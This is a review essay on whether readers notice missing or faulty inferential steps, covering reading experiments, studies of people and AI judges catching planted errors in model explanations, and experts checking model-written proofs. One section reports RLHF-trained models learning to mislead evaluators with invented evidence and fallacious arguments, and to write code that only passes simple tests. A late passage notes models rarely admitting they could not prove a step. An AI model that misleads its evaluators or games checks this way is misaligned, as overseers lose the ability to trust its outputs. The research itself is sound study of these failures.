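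Better training results don't show that the added steps were correct. When the researchers had an automated scorer rate CoT-Bridge's steps, 2.08% of those in one collection got the lowest marks. Removing low-scoring steps changed average accuracy by less than two points, and more often lowered it than raised it. Either the scorer was wrong about many of those steps, or a model can learn from a flawed step as long as the solution around it is coherent. CoT-Bridge had also learned from gaps where a step had been deleted, so it got no practice in training with gaps that no sound step could fill, like the one before "Whales are mammals".

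## Whether readers check the inferences they accept

The argument that implicit links hide bad inferences depends on readers accepting a link without testing its warrant. Psychologists can study this only indirectly, by timing how long someone spends on a sentence and then asking about the premise behind it. Most of their experiments use short texts by human writers, and the results depend heavily on what the readers know and why they are reading.

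### Registering a cause and checking the rule behind it

In *Propositional Integration and World-Knowledge Inference*, Cozijn, Noordman and Vonk (2011) distinguish two things a reader can do with a sentence about a man who was late because of a traffic jam. In *propositional integration*, the reader registers that the jam is the cause and the delay the effect, for which the word "because" is enough. In a *world-knowledge inference*, the reader also works out the link's warrant, the general rule that traffic jams cause delays, and compares it with what they know about the world.

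The difference between integrating the clauses and drawing the inference is easier to see in their other example, that history is not a science because particular facts matter more in it than causal laws. A reader who only integrates the clauses learns that the writer offers the second as the reason for the first. If the reader also draws the inference, they get a rule about what disqualifies a discipline from being a science, and can ask whether that rule would wrongly exclude geology.

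Cozijn, Noordman and Vonk tested whether the two processes happen at different moments by tracking the eyes of 40 Dutch students as they read seven-sentence stories about everyday events. In half of the stories, "because" (*omdat* in Dutch) joined an effect to its cause, and in the other half a full stop separated them. With "because", readers spent less time on the middle of the second clause (649 milliseconds, compared with 749 without it) but more time on the last few words (512 milliseconds, compared with 448). The researchers' interpretation is that "because" helps readers see how the new clause fits, so they move through it faster, but also prompts them to check the rule once they have read enough to know what it is.

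Readers might also pause longer at the end because the sentence with "because" is longer. In a second experiment, students therefore had to judge as fast as they could whether a statement such as "A traffic jam leads to a delay" was true. They took 2,317 milliseconds if the story had contained "because" and 2,406 if it hadn't. Cozijn and colleagues take this as a sign that students who had read "because" had already inferred the rule. That is plausible, but students who had only registered the link could also have answered faster, since they had to judge the statement against the story and the version with "because" stated that this jam caused this delay.

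### The spray-can sentence

In 1992, Noordman, Vonk and Kempff tested rules less familiar than the fact that traffic jams cause delays. *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, by Noordman, Vonk and colleagues, reviews that work alongside the group's later experiments. One of the 1992 texts, about spray cans, contained the sentence "Chlorine compounds make good propellants, because they react with almost no other substance." The unstated premise is that a propellant must not react with the product in the can. A questionnaire confirmed that readers did not already know such relations.

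Some readers got a text that stated the premise before this sentence, and others got one that left it out. Readers who work out the premise themselves should read the sentence faster when the text has just stated it. Reading the sentence took 3,807 milliseconds when the text had stated the premise and 3,921 when it hadn't. The difference was not statistically significant, so readers had apparently read on without working out the premise.

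After the text, readers judged a statement of the premise itself. Those who had seen the premise earlier took 2,657 milliseconds and the others took 2,955, a significant difference. Noordman and colleagues conclude that the second group worked out the premise only when the task required it. They could do so because they remembered that the text presented one thing as the cause of the other. But people also confirm a statement faster when they have recently read it, whatever they inferred in between, so this result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems.

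The follow-up provides stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on small differences in time. The researchers replaced the premise with its opposite, so the text now stated that propellants must combine with the product in the can, then described it as an advantage that chlorine compounds react with almost nothing. Readers don't need to know chemistry to see the contradiction. Of the readers asked to check the texts for possible improvements, 76% missed it. Of those who knew that there might be an inconsistency and that they should correct it, 45% missed it.

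Some of these readers may have worked out the premise but forgotten the earlier sentence, or noticed the clash and blamed their own ignorance of propellants. The reason makes little difference to anyone who relies on readers to catch such a fault. But the chapter gives no rate of false alarms, so it's unclear how often the warned readers would have objected to a sound text.

### Reading with a question in mind

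Readers did work out unfamiliar premises when they had a reason to. In one experiment, they received a question before the text and had to answer it afterwards. Some got a question about the causal link ("How do spray cans work?"), and others got one about a later part of the text. In another experiment, readers judged whether each sentence was consistent with the ones before it. The table shows how long they spent on the "because" sentence.

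| Task | Premise stated earlier | Premise not stated | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 3,807 ms | 3,921 ms | 114 ms (not significant) |
| Answering a question about the link | 4,700 ms | 5,411 ms | 711 ms |
| Answering a question about something else | 4,243 ms | 4,014 ms | none |
| Judging each sentence for consistency | 5,478 ms | 6,093 ms | 615 ms |

The large savings in the second and fourth rows suggest that these readers derived the premise as they read. They also make the result for ordinary reading more credible, since the method can evidently detect the inference when it occurs. The comparison between the two kinds of question is the best evidence, because they differed only in the reader's purpose, and stating the premise had significantly different effects.

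The verification times are less consistent. After judging sentences for consistency, readers confirmed the premise 273 milliseconds faster if the text had stated it. This difference was not significant, which Noordman and colleagues take as support for the view that readers had already drawn the inference. After ordinary reading the difference was 298 milliseconds, which they take as evidence that readers hadn't. Two differences of nearly the same size can't support opposite conclusions, so the case depends on the reading times and the missed contradictions.

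Readers took about 50% longer per sentence when checking for consistency than when reading normally, although they must have spent part of the extra time making the judgement. Reading with a question in mind adds less time, and people who ask a model something already have a question in mind when they read the answer. That should help them with links that bear directly on what they asked. With links that settle a side issue, they are probably more like the readers whose question was about another part of the text.

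### Familiar subjects and expert readers

When the subject is familiar, readers infer premises without any special task. In one of the group's stories, a girl was looking for a room to rent. The room was large, "but" she couldn't make music in it, which is a drawback only if she wants to make music. Readers read the "but" clause in 1,473 milliseconds if the story had already mentioned this wish and 1,536 if it hadn't. This gap was statistically significant, though smaller than the one for the spray cans in ordinary reading, and the later verification times hardly differed.

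The spray-can texts and the everyday stories differ in many ways besides familiarity, so the researchers gave the same economics texts to advanced doctoral students in economics and to doctoral students in fields such as psychology and linguistics. Both groups first rated their familiarity with the material on a seven-point scale. They were about equally familiar with the concepts in the chosen passages (6.05 for the economists and 5.95 for the others), so vocabulary was not the obstacle. But the economists were much more familiar with the relations between the concepts (6.22 versus 3.91).

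One passage said that inflation had caused a fall in American exports because it was weakening the country's competitive position. The reader has to supply the premise that a weaker competitive position reduces exports. When the text first stated that competitive position strongly affects exports, the economists read the "because" clause 422 milliseconds faster. The others read it 111 milliseconds faster, which was not a significant difference. It seems that the economists inferred the premise when it was not stated and the others did not, although all of them knew what exports and inflation were.

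The sentence that the researchers added may also have helped the economists more because it left out the direction in which competitive position influences exports. Economists could recall the direction, but the others had to work it out, so they started with less of the premise.

Noordman and colleagues also say that the experts drew the inference even without "because", and suggest that experts read more carefully in their own field. The first claim may well be true, but they don't give the evidence for it, since every experiment with experts that they describe used sentences containing "because".

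Many readers of the whale explanation are comparable to the non-economists. They know what whales, mammals and breathing are, and have probably seen a film of a turtle coming up for air. But they have no stored connection between surfacing to breathe and being a mammal, because there isn't one. On this account, nothing comes to mind when they reach "Whales are mammals", and they read on.

### Evidence for more routine checking

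Murray Singer and his collaborators have argued that readers check links as a normal part of understanding. Their examples are pairs of sentences with no connective, such as "Julie took an aspirin. Her headache went away." In *The role of working memory capacity and knowledge access in text inference*, Singer and Ritchot (1996) argue that a reader who infers that the aspirin ended the headache first derives the linking fact that aspirin relieves headaches, and accepts the connection only after comparing that fact with what they know. Singer and Ritchot call this comparison *validation*.

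In one test, some people read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and that the fire went out. Others read that she placed the bucket by the bonfire and that the fire went out. Everyone then answered the question "Does water extinguish fire?" The first group answered faster, which suggests that the story had already brought the fact to mind. This advantage disappeared when people answered after reading only the first sentence, so the words alone don't explain it.

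Singer and Ritchot's own experiment tested whether the effect persists when other sentences separate the two that the reader must connect. In one example, Valerie either left early for a birthday party or left the party early. In both versions she then spent an hour shopping, but only the first suggests that she was buying a present. The 192 students answered questions such as "Do birthday parties involve presents?" faster after the versions that suggested a motive, by 142 milliseconds when the two sentences were adjacent and by 151 when four others came between them.

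The size of the effect varied a good deal between readers. Singer and Ritchot had measured how many words each student could keep in mind while reading and how well they combined new facts with old knowledge. Students who did well on only one of these tests showed the largest effects, 248 and 167 milliseconds, compared with 77 for those who did well on both and 81 for those who did badly on both. Singer and Ritchot suggest that the best readers saw a possible connection even in the control version (Valerie might have bought a present after leaving), while the weakest were busy with the words and sentences themselves. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, but it suggests that a small effect can come from very thorough reading as well as from very shallow reading.

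These results conflict with the conclusion that readers need "because" to infer even a familiar rule, but less than it seems, since the two groups made different comparisons. Cozijn and colleagues compared the same causal story with and without "because" and found signs of more inference with it, which doesn't show that readers made no inference without it. Singer and Ritchot compared a causal pair with a non-causal pair, neither containing a connective, and found some inference in the causal one. Both results make sense if readers often draw an easy inference unprompted, and a connective makes them more likely to draw it or to draw it fully.

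The disagreement about unfamiliar subjects is harder to settle. Singer, Harkness and Stewart (1997) found the same kind of inference in explanatory texts, using different materials and readers who were not in a hurry. The spray-can result may be partly due to difficult texts or quick reading, so it doesn't show that people never work out unfamiliar premises in ordinary reading. But even if readers often work out such premises, most of those asked to improve the text missed a sentence that contradicted the one they needed.

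Both sides also found that instructions matter. Singer and Ritchot report that the advantage for causal pairs disappeared when people had to proofread the sentences. This may help explain the 76%, if readers looking for improvements focused mainly on the wording.

### Thinking of a premise and finding it false

Most of these experiments used true premises, such as "water extinguishes fire" and "traffic jams cause delays". A faster answer to "Does water extinguish fire?" shows that the reader had the fact in mind, but not that the reader would have objected to a false premise.

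In *Causal abductive reasoning in discourse processing*, Solstad and Bott gave readers causal links that conflicted with common knowledge. In one of their German stories, a man's new dishwasher broke down "because" he followed the instructions. In another, a commuter arrived safely because he overslept. The next sentence supplied the missing part of the explanation, which for the dishwasher was an error in the instructions. In other versions, readers learned of the error beforehand.

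When stories like the dishwasher one held back the missing part, the 27 students looked back from the surprising outcome 16% of the time on first reading it, compared with 7% to 8% when they already knew that part. They also spent longer rereading the supposed cause. In stories like the one about the commuter, where cause and effect are unrelated, they spent about 190 milliseconds longer on the outcome when they first reached it. Readers can therefore notice a bad warrant almost at once when it concerns everyday things like dishwashers or trains. However, Solstad and Bott measured eye movements, not whether readers accepted the explanation, and a reader who slows down may still accept it.

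Readers new to a subject may have nothing to compare the premise with. According to Cozijn and colleagues, if these readers draw the inference at all, they assume the writer is relying on the premise and add it to what they know. Noordman and colleagues call this learning, which is the right word when the writer is reliable. But if the premise is false, as in the whale explanation, a careful reader who can't think of a counterexample learns a false rule that a careless reader would not learn. Advice to read more slowly is therefore not enough for beginners, who also need an independent way to test the premise.

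### From nine sentences to a long explanation

The texts in these experiments were mostly two to ten sentences long, none was written by a language model, and nearly all the readers were university students. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how many bad links a reader would miss in a model's explanation. The influence of knowledge and purpose is more likely to hold there too, because it appeared with several kinds of text and doesn't depend on who wrote them. If so, people who ask a model about a subject they don't know may miss more of the bad links.

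Readers probably check inferences less reliably in longer explanations, although the evidence is indirect. Four intervening sentences did no measurable harm in Singer and Ritchot's stories, but those sentences described a simple drive to the shops. In a long explanation, the intervening text may contain a dozen other inferences that the reader has to follow.

Readers may also forget inferred premises sooner than stated ones. In a second experiment with economists, readers judged the premise either right after the "because" sentence or at the end of the text. When the text had stated the premise, they took about the same time at both points (4,569 and 4,656 milliseconds). When they had to infer it, they took 4,919 milliseconds right after the sentence and 5,950 at the end. These were experts reading about their own field in texts of about nine sentences. A reader who infers a doubtful premise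 early in a much longer explanation may no longer have it in mind when they reach the conclusion that depends on it.

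## How often missing steps in model explanations are noticed

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave readers explanations written by a language model, with errors planted in most of them. In a revised version of the paper, they also tested automated judges on the same texts.

### One explanation for each reader

The 800 participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The 400 situations came from MORALISE, a dataset that labels each situation acceptable or unacceptable based on the consensus of annotators. Half of the model's verdicts contradicted these labels.

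GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the explanations. The researchers left some clean and altered the others in one of three ways. Here is an invented example, about a picture of a man on a train with his hand in a woman's bag:

> (1) The man is reaching into the woman's bag. (2) She is looking out of the window. (3) She hasn't agreed to this. (4) Going through someone's things without their agreement wrongs them. (5) What he is doing is morally unacceptable.

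Deleting sentence 3 removes a premise the verdict depends on, because without it, she may have asked him to find her phone. Changing the sentence to "She has agreed to this" makes the reasoning contradict the verdict. Adding that a second man is keeping watch fabricates a detail, because the picture shows no such man. Park and colleagues call every deleted step an omission, even if readers could safely supply it.

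Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

### How well readers told flawed explanations from clean ones

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | *d′* | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | | 4.21 | 3.23 |
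| Deleted step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Fabricated detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When an explanation was missing a step, 39.4% of readers reported an error. That figure overstates how many noticed the missing step, because 15.5% of readers reported an error when the explanation had none. Participants also didn't have to say what the error was, so someone who objected to the wrong sentence still counted as having found it.

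The third column, *d′* ("d-prime"), is not in the paper but follows from its percentages. It measures how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, separately from how ready they are to report an error. It assumes that every explanation makes a reader more or less suspicious, and that the reader reports an error when the suspicion passes some threshold. If suspicion follows one bell curve for clean explanations and another of the same width for flawed ones, *d′* is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

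*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Readers flagged 39.4% of items with deleted steps (*H*) and 15.5% of sound items (*F*). Converting these shares to positions on the standard bell curve gives z(0.394) = −0.27 and z(0.155) = −1.02. The difference, *d′*, is 0.75. A *d′* of 0 would mean that readers couldn't tell flawed items from sound ones.

On the same assumptions, a reader shown a clean explanation beside one with a deleted step would pick out the flawed one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For a contradiction, the figure is about 86%. With roughly 200 people in each group, the *d′* for deleted steps could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0. The estimate may also understate a typical reader's ability, because pooling people with different thresholds tends to lower *d′*.

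Readers reported errors more often when the verdict didn't match the label. When it matched, 4% reported an error in a clean explanation and 31% in one with a deleted step. When it didn't, the figures were 27% and 48%. Park and colleagues suggest that some readers took their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of an error in the reasoning. But if a verdict is wrong and every step follows, at least one premise must be wrong, so some of the 27% may have had a sound objection.

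Readers discriminated better when the verdict matched the label (*d′* of about 1.3) than when it didn't (0.6), although 4% of such a group is only about four people. Disagreement with the verdict thus made people report more errors but didn't make them better at finding the missing step.

### Whether the verdict needed the deleted step

Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have found the deleted step too obvious to mention. For example, most people who see a stranger's hand in a woman's bag will assume that she hasn't agreed to it, so a writer can reasonably leave that step out. The study deleted sentences that a judge rated as important to the verdict, but readers can easily infer some important steps themselves.

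Suppose a third of the deleted steps were harmless, and readers flagged those explanations only as often as clean ones. They would then have flagged about 51% of the explanations with a real gap, well below the 69% for contradictions. The two rates would be equal only if about 55% of the deleted steps were harmless. That seems high for sentences chosen for their importance, but nobody checked how many of them readers could have filled in themselves.

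Some readers may also have noticed the gap and still answered no, because the question asked about "a factual or logical error" and a missing premise is not obviously one. Both objections suggest that readers are better at noticing real gaps than the 39.4% implies.

### Trust after a missed error

Among readers of altered explanations, those who reported an error rated their agreement at 3.30 and their trust at 1.99 on average. Those who reported none gave average ratings of 4.08 and 3.12, close to those for unaltered explanations. Park and colleagues conclude that when an error goes unnoticed, people rely on the system as if the explanation had no error.

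But the verdict people saw also affects the comparison. Readers missed more errors when the verdict matched the label, and they agreed much more with those verdicts regardless of the reasoning. Based on the paper's breakdown, this difference alone would produce about three-quarters of the gap in agreement and a third of the gap in trust. So the evidence that a missed error leaves trust intact is stronger than the evidence about agreement.

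In 27.5% of the cases with a deleted step, readers missed the error and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher, about twice the share for contradictions (14.5%) and fabrications (13.0%). An appendix gives higher rates for deleted steps, 42% when the verdict matched the label and 35% when it didn't, which can't average to 27.5%. The 35% is hard to believe because readers in that group gave average ratings of only 2.81 for agreement and 1.98 for trust.

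### Confident wording

The researchers also varied how certain the explanations sounded. They used words such as "definitely" and "obvious" in confident versions and "might" and "possibly" in hedged ones. Readers reported errors in 40.5% of the confident explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones. Average agreement and trust hardly changed.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. The paper describes the percentages for the three tones as averages over the three types of error, but they are too low for that. They average 46%, whereas readers reported errors in about 58% of altered explanations and about 48% of all explanations, including the clean ones. The tone percentages therefore appear to include false alarms on clean explanations. Confident wording may have made readers less willing to report errors without making them worse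 at telling flawed explanations from sound ones. The drop was largest for deleted steps, which is some evidence that readers did miss more of them, but deciding between these two possibilities would require a separate *d′* for each tone.

### Automated judges on the same texts

The researchers asked the same general question about errors of six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small models with downloadable weights. The models found 30% to 68% of the deleted steps, 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the fabrications. Like the human readers, they had the most trouble with deleted steps. Park and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because contradictions and false details appear in the text, while nothing marks a missing step. All six models are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

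Asking the judge again doesn't help much with finding deleted steps. In a test with five calls for each text, the judge caught contradictions in every call and fabrications in 95.6% of calls, but deleted steps in only 28.4%. If each call had an independent 28.4% chance of catching a deleted step, five calls would catch it at least once about 81% of the time, but the actual figure was 42%. The judge missed the other 58% in all five calls, so its failures were quite consistent, although Park and colleagues call the detection of omissions unstable.

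The prompt's wording made a much larger difference. With the general question, a judge found 31% of the deleted steps and raised false alarms on 20% of the clean explanations. When the prompt defined the three types of error, the judge found 79% of the deleted steps with the same false alarm rate. When the prompt also told the judge to check whether a necessary premise was missing, it found 90%, but its false alarm rate rose to 50%.

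Park and colleagues describe the last change as trading accuracy on clean texts for sensitivity to omissions. The judge also got worse at distinguishing clean texts from those with omissions (*d′* fell from about 1.6 to 1.3). It caught fewer contradictions (82%, down from 98%) and fabrications (80%, down from 99%), apparently because it focused too much on finding gaps.

The rise from 31% to 79% suggests that the judge had difficulty with the general question largely because it didn't count a missing step as an error. The same may be true of people, but the study didn't give participants the definitions. The 79% may also overstate how well the judge detects missing steps. The researchers had a judge confirm that each altered text contained the intended error, and they redid any that failed, so a deleted step that a judge couldn't detect was less likely to end up in the test.

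### How many reported errors would be real

Suppose that 20 of every 100 explanations have a missing step and the other 80 are clean. The rates above would then give these results:

| Checker | Missing steps found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 80 | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 8 | 12 | 39% |
| Judge with the general question | 6 | 16 | 28% |
| Judge with definitions of the errors | 16 | 16 | 50% |
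| Judge told to look for missing premises | 18 | 40 | 31% |

Someone who picked explanations at random would be right 20% of the time, so the judge's reports are of little use when it is asked the general question. The judge finds two more missing premises when told to look for them than when given only the definitions, but it also raises 24 more false alarms. That might be worthwhile for a safety manual, where a missed gap could hurt someone, but rarely for a low-stakes answer, such as one about whales.

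The figure for human readers is an average of two cases. About two-thirds of their reports would be correct when the verdict matches the label, but only about 31% when it doesn't.

### Whether missing steps are the commonest error

Readers' failure to notice missing steps matters less if models seldom leave out necessary ones. Park and colleagues had the six models explain their verdicts on 200 situations, used GPT-5.2 to classify the errors, and concluded that omissions were the most frequent type. They reported omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of "profiled chains", which seems to mean that more than half of all the explanations had a missing step.

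The 56% to 68% is most likely the share of flawed explanations that had an omission. It can't be the share of all explanations for GPT-5.2, one of the six models, because in a separate check the judge found an error of any type in only 19% to 26% of that model's explanations, depending on the prompt. With the original prompt, 23% of them were flawed, so about 13% to 16% would have an omission. At that rate, only about 30% of the errors that human readers reported would be real.

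Even 13% may be too high, because with the definitions in its prompt, the judge reported errors in 20% of the clean explanations. At that rate, it would have reported errors in about a fifth of GPT-5.2's explanations even if all of them were sound, and 19% to 26% is close to that. The false alarms may also have increased the apparent share of omissions, because annotators' disagreements about clean explanations were usually over borderline omissions. Two annotators reviewed a sample and reached 92% agreement, which is some support for the classification, but it is unclear from the paper whether they agreed with the judge or with each other.

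The numbers in the separate check are also inconsistent. It covered 50 situations for each prompt, but neither 19% nor 23% of 50 is a whole number, so either the rates or the sample size must be wrong. This study is weak evidence that omissions are the most common error, though they may well be. Missing premises were the most common error in the WorldTree explanations of school science.

### Other subjects and longer texts

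Park and colleagues chose moral questions about pictures partly as a worst case. Readers can't look up the right verdict, they have moral intuitions of their own, and a picture can make a flawed account seem coherent. Readers may do better on subjects where they can check the answer. But most people know enough about handbags and strangers to notice a gap in the reasoning, whereas someone who asks a model about chemistry may not. The study also asked people directly whether there was an error, a prompt they wouldn't get when reading a model's answer at home.

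The explanations must have been short, since half the participants finished the whole task in less than 6.8 minutes. The study therefore can't show how detection changes with length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of explanations, but it measured readers' confidence in the answer instead of whether they detected errors. Its 301 participants read a model's explanation and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

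People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The length could hardly have improved it, because the model chose its answer before writing the explanation. Trusting a detailed explanation makes some sense when a person wrote it, since most people struggle to write at length about something they don't understand, but language models can do this easily.

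Steyvers and colleagues also found that when the explanation's wording was hedged to match the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confident tone is therefore useful to readers if the model uses it only for answers that are likely to be right.

### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first to produce outputs that score well on the predictions. If people approve of bad arguments that look good, the model may learn to write them.

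In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. When the training used a different source of human judgements, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

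After the first kind of training, the evaluators made the wrong decision 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Wen and colleagues report that the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write consistent but untrue arguments, some with subtle causal fallacies.

The time limit must have contributed a good deal. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,750 words, which would take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But the same thing happened in a programming task, where they had ten minutes and could run the code. The training for that task rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval, because a pilot study had shown people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. After this training, the share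 of faulty programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

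## Checking long proofs written by models

In a mathematical proof, unlike in an everyday explanation, a step is invalid if its warrant, the general rule that justifies it, has even one exception. This holds even if the conclusion is true. Mathematicians also count a missing warrant as a fault unless the reader can easily supply it. These standards make proofs the clearest test of whether readers can check that one step in a text follows from another. Software can check a proof written in a formal language, but a reader has to check one written in ordinary sentences and formulas.

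Here is a short proof that the square roots of the whole numbers eventually pass any number you choose:

> (1) If one positive number is smaller than another, its square root is smaller too. (2) Every whole number *n* is smaller than *n* + 1. (3) So √*n* is always smaller than √(*n* + 1), which means the square roots keep increasing. (4) Therefore the square roots eventually pass any number you choose.

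All four statements are true, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. But step 4 assumes that a sequence that keeps increasing eventually passes every number. This is false, because the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on keeps increasing but never reaches 1. A sound proof would show that the square roots eventually pass any positive number *M*, because every whole number larger than *M*² has a square root larger than *M*. A reader who checks only whether each statement is true will accept the flawed proof.

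### How students check a proof

Lara Alcock and Keith Weber (2005) gave 13 undergraduates an argument much like this one. Six rejected it, but only two for a sound mathematical reason. When the interviewer asked whether the last line followed from the earlier ones, ten rejected it. Most students could apparently see the gap once someone pointed them to it. But the question was also a hint, and the students had no sound proof for comparison, so some may have changed their minds only because the interviewer seemed to expect it.

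Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, divide the reader's task into three parts: noticing that a step needs a warrant, working out which warrant the writer intended, and judging whether it is true. In the square-root proof, the last part is easy for anyone who has done the first two. Students often fail even with simple proofs. In a 2003 study by Annie and John Selden, eight undergraduates judged four short proofs about whole numbers and did no better than chance.

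### What mathematicians do differently

In a 2012 study, Inglis and Alcock compared 18 first-year students with 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University. Everyone read six short proofs on a screen, for as long as they liked, and decided whether each was valid. Cameras under the screen recorded where they looked.

Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes, which the mathematicians reliably caught and the students did not. The mathematicians disagreed about the other three, splitting six to six on one of them. One mathematician thought that proof was probably valid but worried about how many assumptions it left to the reader. Another couldn't tell which definitions of the exponential function and the logarithm the writer had started from. Weber found less disagreement in 2008, when eight mathematicians judged the Seldens' four proofs. All eight agreed on two of the proofs, one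 dissented on the third, and two dissented on the fourth.

Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations. Some mathematicians may have overlooked errors that others saw, in which case a short conversation should resolve the disagreement, or mathematicians may apply different standards. The remarks about the proof that split them evenly fit the second explanation better, because both mathematicians objected to what the writer had left unstated and neither pointed to a false step. Experts can therefore agree about what makes a step valid and still disagree about how much a writer may leave out.

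The eye movements suggest that mathematicians pay more attention to the logic than students do. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians. Both groups spent about six minutes in total on the formulas, but the mathematicians spent roughly seven minutes on the words and the students roughly five. A proof usually uses words to state how its lines are connected.

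Mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often than students. Alcock adds on the Oxford University Press blog (2016) that they did so particularly when the proof left the justification for a step implicit. We would expect this if they noticed that a warrant was missing and went back to look for it. But eye movements don't show why someone looks at a line, or whether they find what they need. Students may look back less because they know too little to notice the gap. If so, advice to reread wouldn't help them much.

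Even experts don't always recover the writer's warrant for a step. Some of the mathematicians Weber studied filled a gap by trying a few examples or making their own informal argument. Similarly, a reader who accepts step 4 of the square-root proof because they thought of *M*² themselves has verified the theorem without verifying the proof as written.

### Whether experts skim first

A reader checking a long proof might save time by getting an overview before looking at the details. Several of the mathematicians Weber interviewed said they did this, but the recordings from Loughborough don't show it. On average, the mathematicians in those recordings had used half of their reading time before they first looked at the last line, and the students about two-thirds.

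Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos replied in 2013 that averages hide differences between individual readings. They argued that half of the mathematicians had finished a first read-through of one proof within 30% of their reading time. Inglis and Alcock answered in *Skimming* that an early glance at the last line doesn't show that someone has read the lines before it. One mathematician's eyes landed on the last line after 0.6% of the reading time, perhaps because of a blink or head movement, and didn't return to it until 51%. Judging from the full recordings, the fastest first read-through of that proof took about 30% of the reader's time, which is slow for skimming.

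Both sides accepted that experts might skim proofs only when the proofs are more complicated. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, later recorded experts reading whole research papers and again found no evidence of skimming. The recordings seem better evidence than the interviews, since people can misremember how they read. The recordings suggest that most experts check a proof by working through it and have no quick method that other readers could copy.

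The reader's purpose also seems to matter less with proofs than with other texts. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in eye movements between reading a proof to check it and reading it to understand it. In the spray-can experiments, by contrast, a question about the causal link changed how people read. Perhaps nobody can understand a proof without working out why each line follows, so checking it and understanding it require much the same reading.

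Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, list three strategies mathematicians use to read proofs: relying on the authority of other mathematicians who have read the proof, reading line by line, and checking how its larger parts fit together. Someone who has just asked a model for a proof can't use the first strategy, because nobody else has read that proof.

### Thirteen judges and 5,062 proofs

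In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, most of them at high-school level. The judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They graded about a tenth of the proofs twice, so each judge completed more than 400 gradings on average over four weeks. They marked 43% of the proofs correct.

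A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least five out of seven points when fully marked. It could contain a small slip, or skip a step that follows with little reasoning. But it failed if the model called a step trivial and it was not immediately obvious why the step held. The models had been told not to skip steps, so the judges had to assume that a model that did this could not derive the step.

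That assumption must sometimes be wrong, since a model may omit a step it could easily have written out. Still, the rule sensibly makes the writer responsible for the gap. Without it, the proof would pass or fail depending on whether the judge could fill the gap.

When two people graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If the proofs in that sample were correct about as often as the rest, kappa was about 0.8, far higher than for experts who label implicit relations. Dekoninck and colleagues calculate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, assuming the judges' mistakes were independent. But if one judge misses a subtle error, the other probably will too. They will then agree on the wrong verdict, and the true error rate will be higher than 5%.

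Most of the disagreements between the Olympiad judges arose because one judge had overlooked an error, not because they applied different standards. Standards seem to have mattered more in the disagreements at Loughborough, where the mathematicians had only their own idea of what "valid" means. The Olympiad judges had written rules, which the team revised after a trial with about 300 proofs, and a coordinator who answered their questions.

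After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, the team began showing them a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that listed up to four possible problems with each proof. Judges reported that this made them faster and better at finding errors. Their verdicts agreed with o4-mini's no more often than before, so the summaries don't seem to have swayed them. But the 90.4% figure doesn't show how well such judges would do without the summaries.

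### Correct answers with faulty proofs

For one part of the corpus, the team took competition problems with definite final answers, kept only the solutions with the correct answer, and had the judges grade the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 reached the correct answer about equally often. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, which left o3 with a correct proof for 59.5% of its answers. Readers therefore can't infer how often a model's reasoning is sound from how often its answers are correct.

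The models seldom warned the reader, although their instructions were to state clearly when they were unsure of a step or couldn't prove it. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

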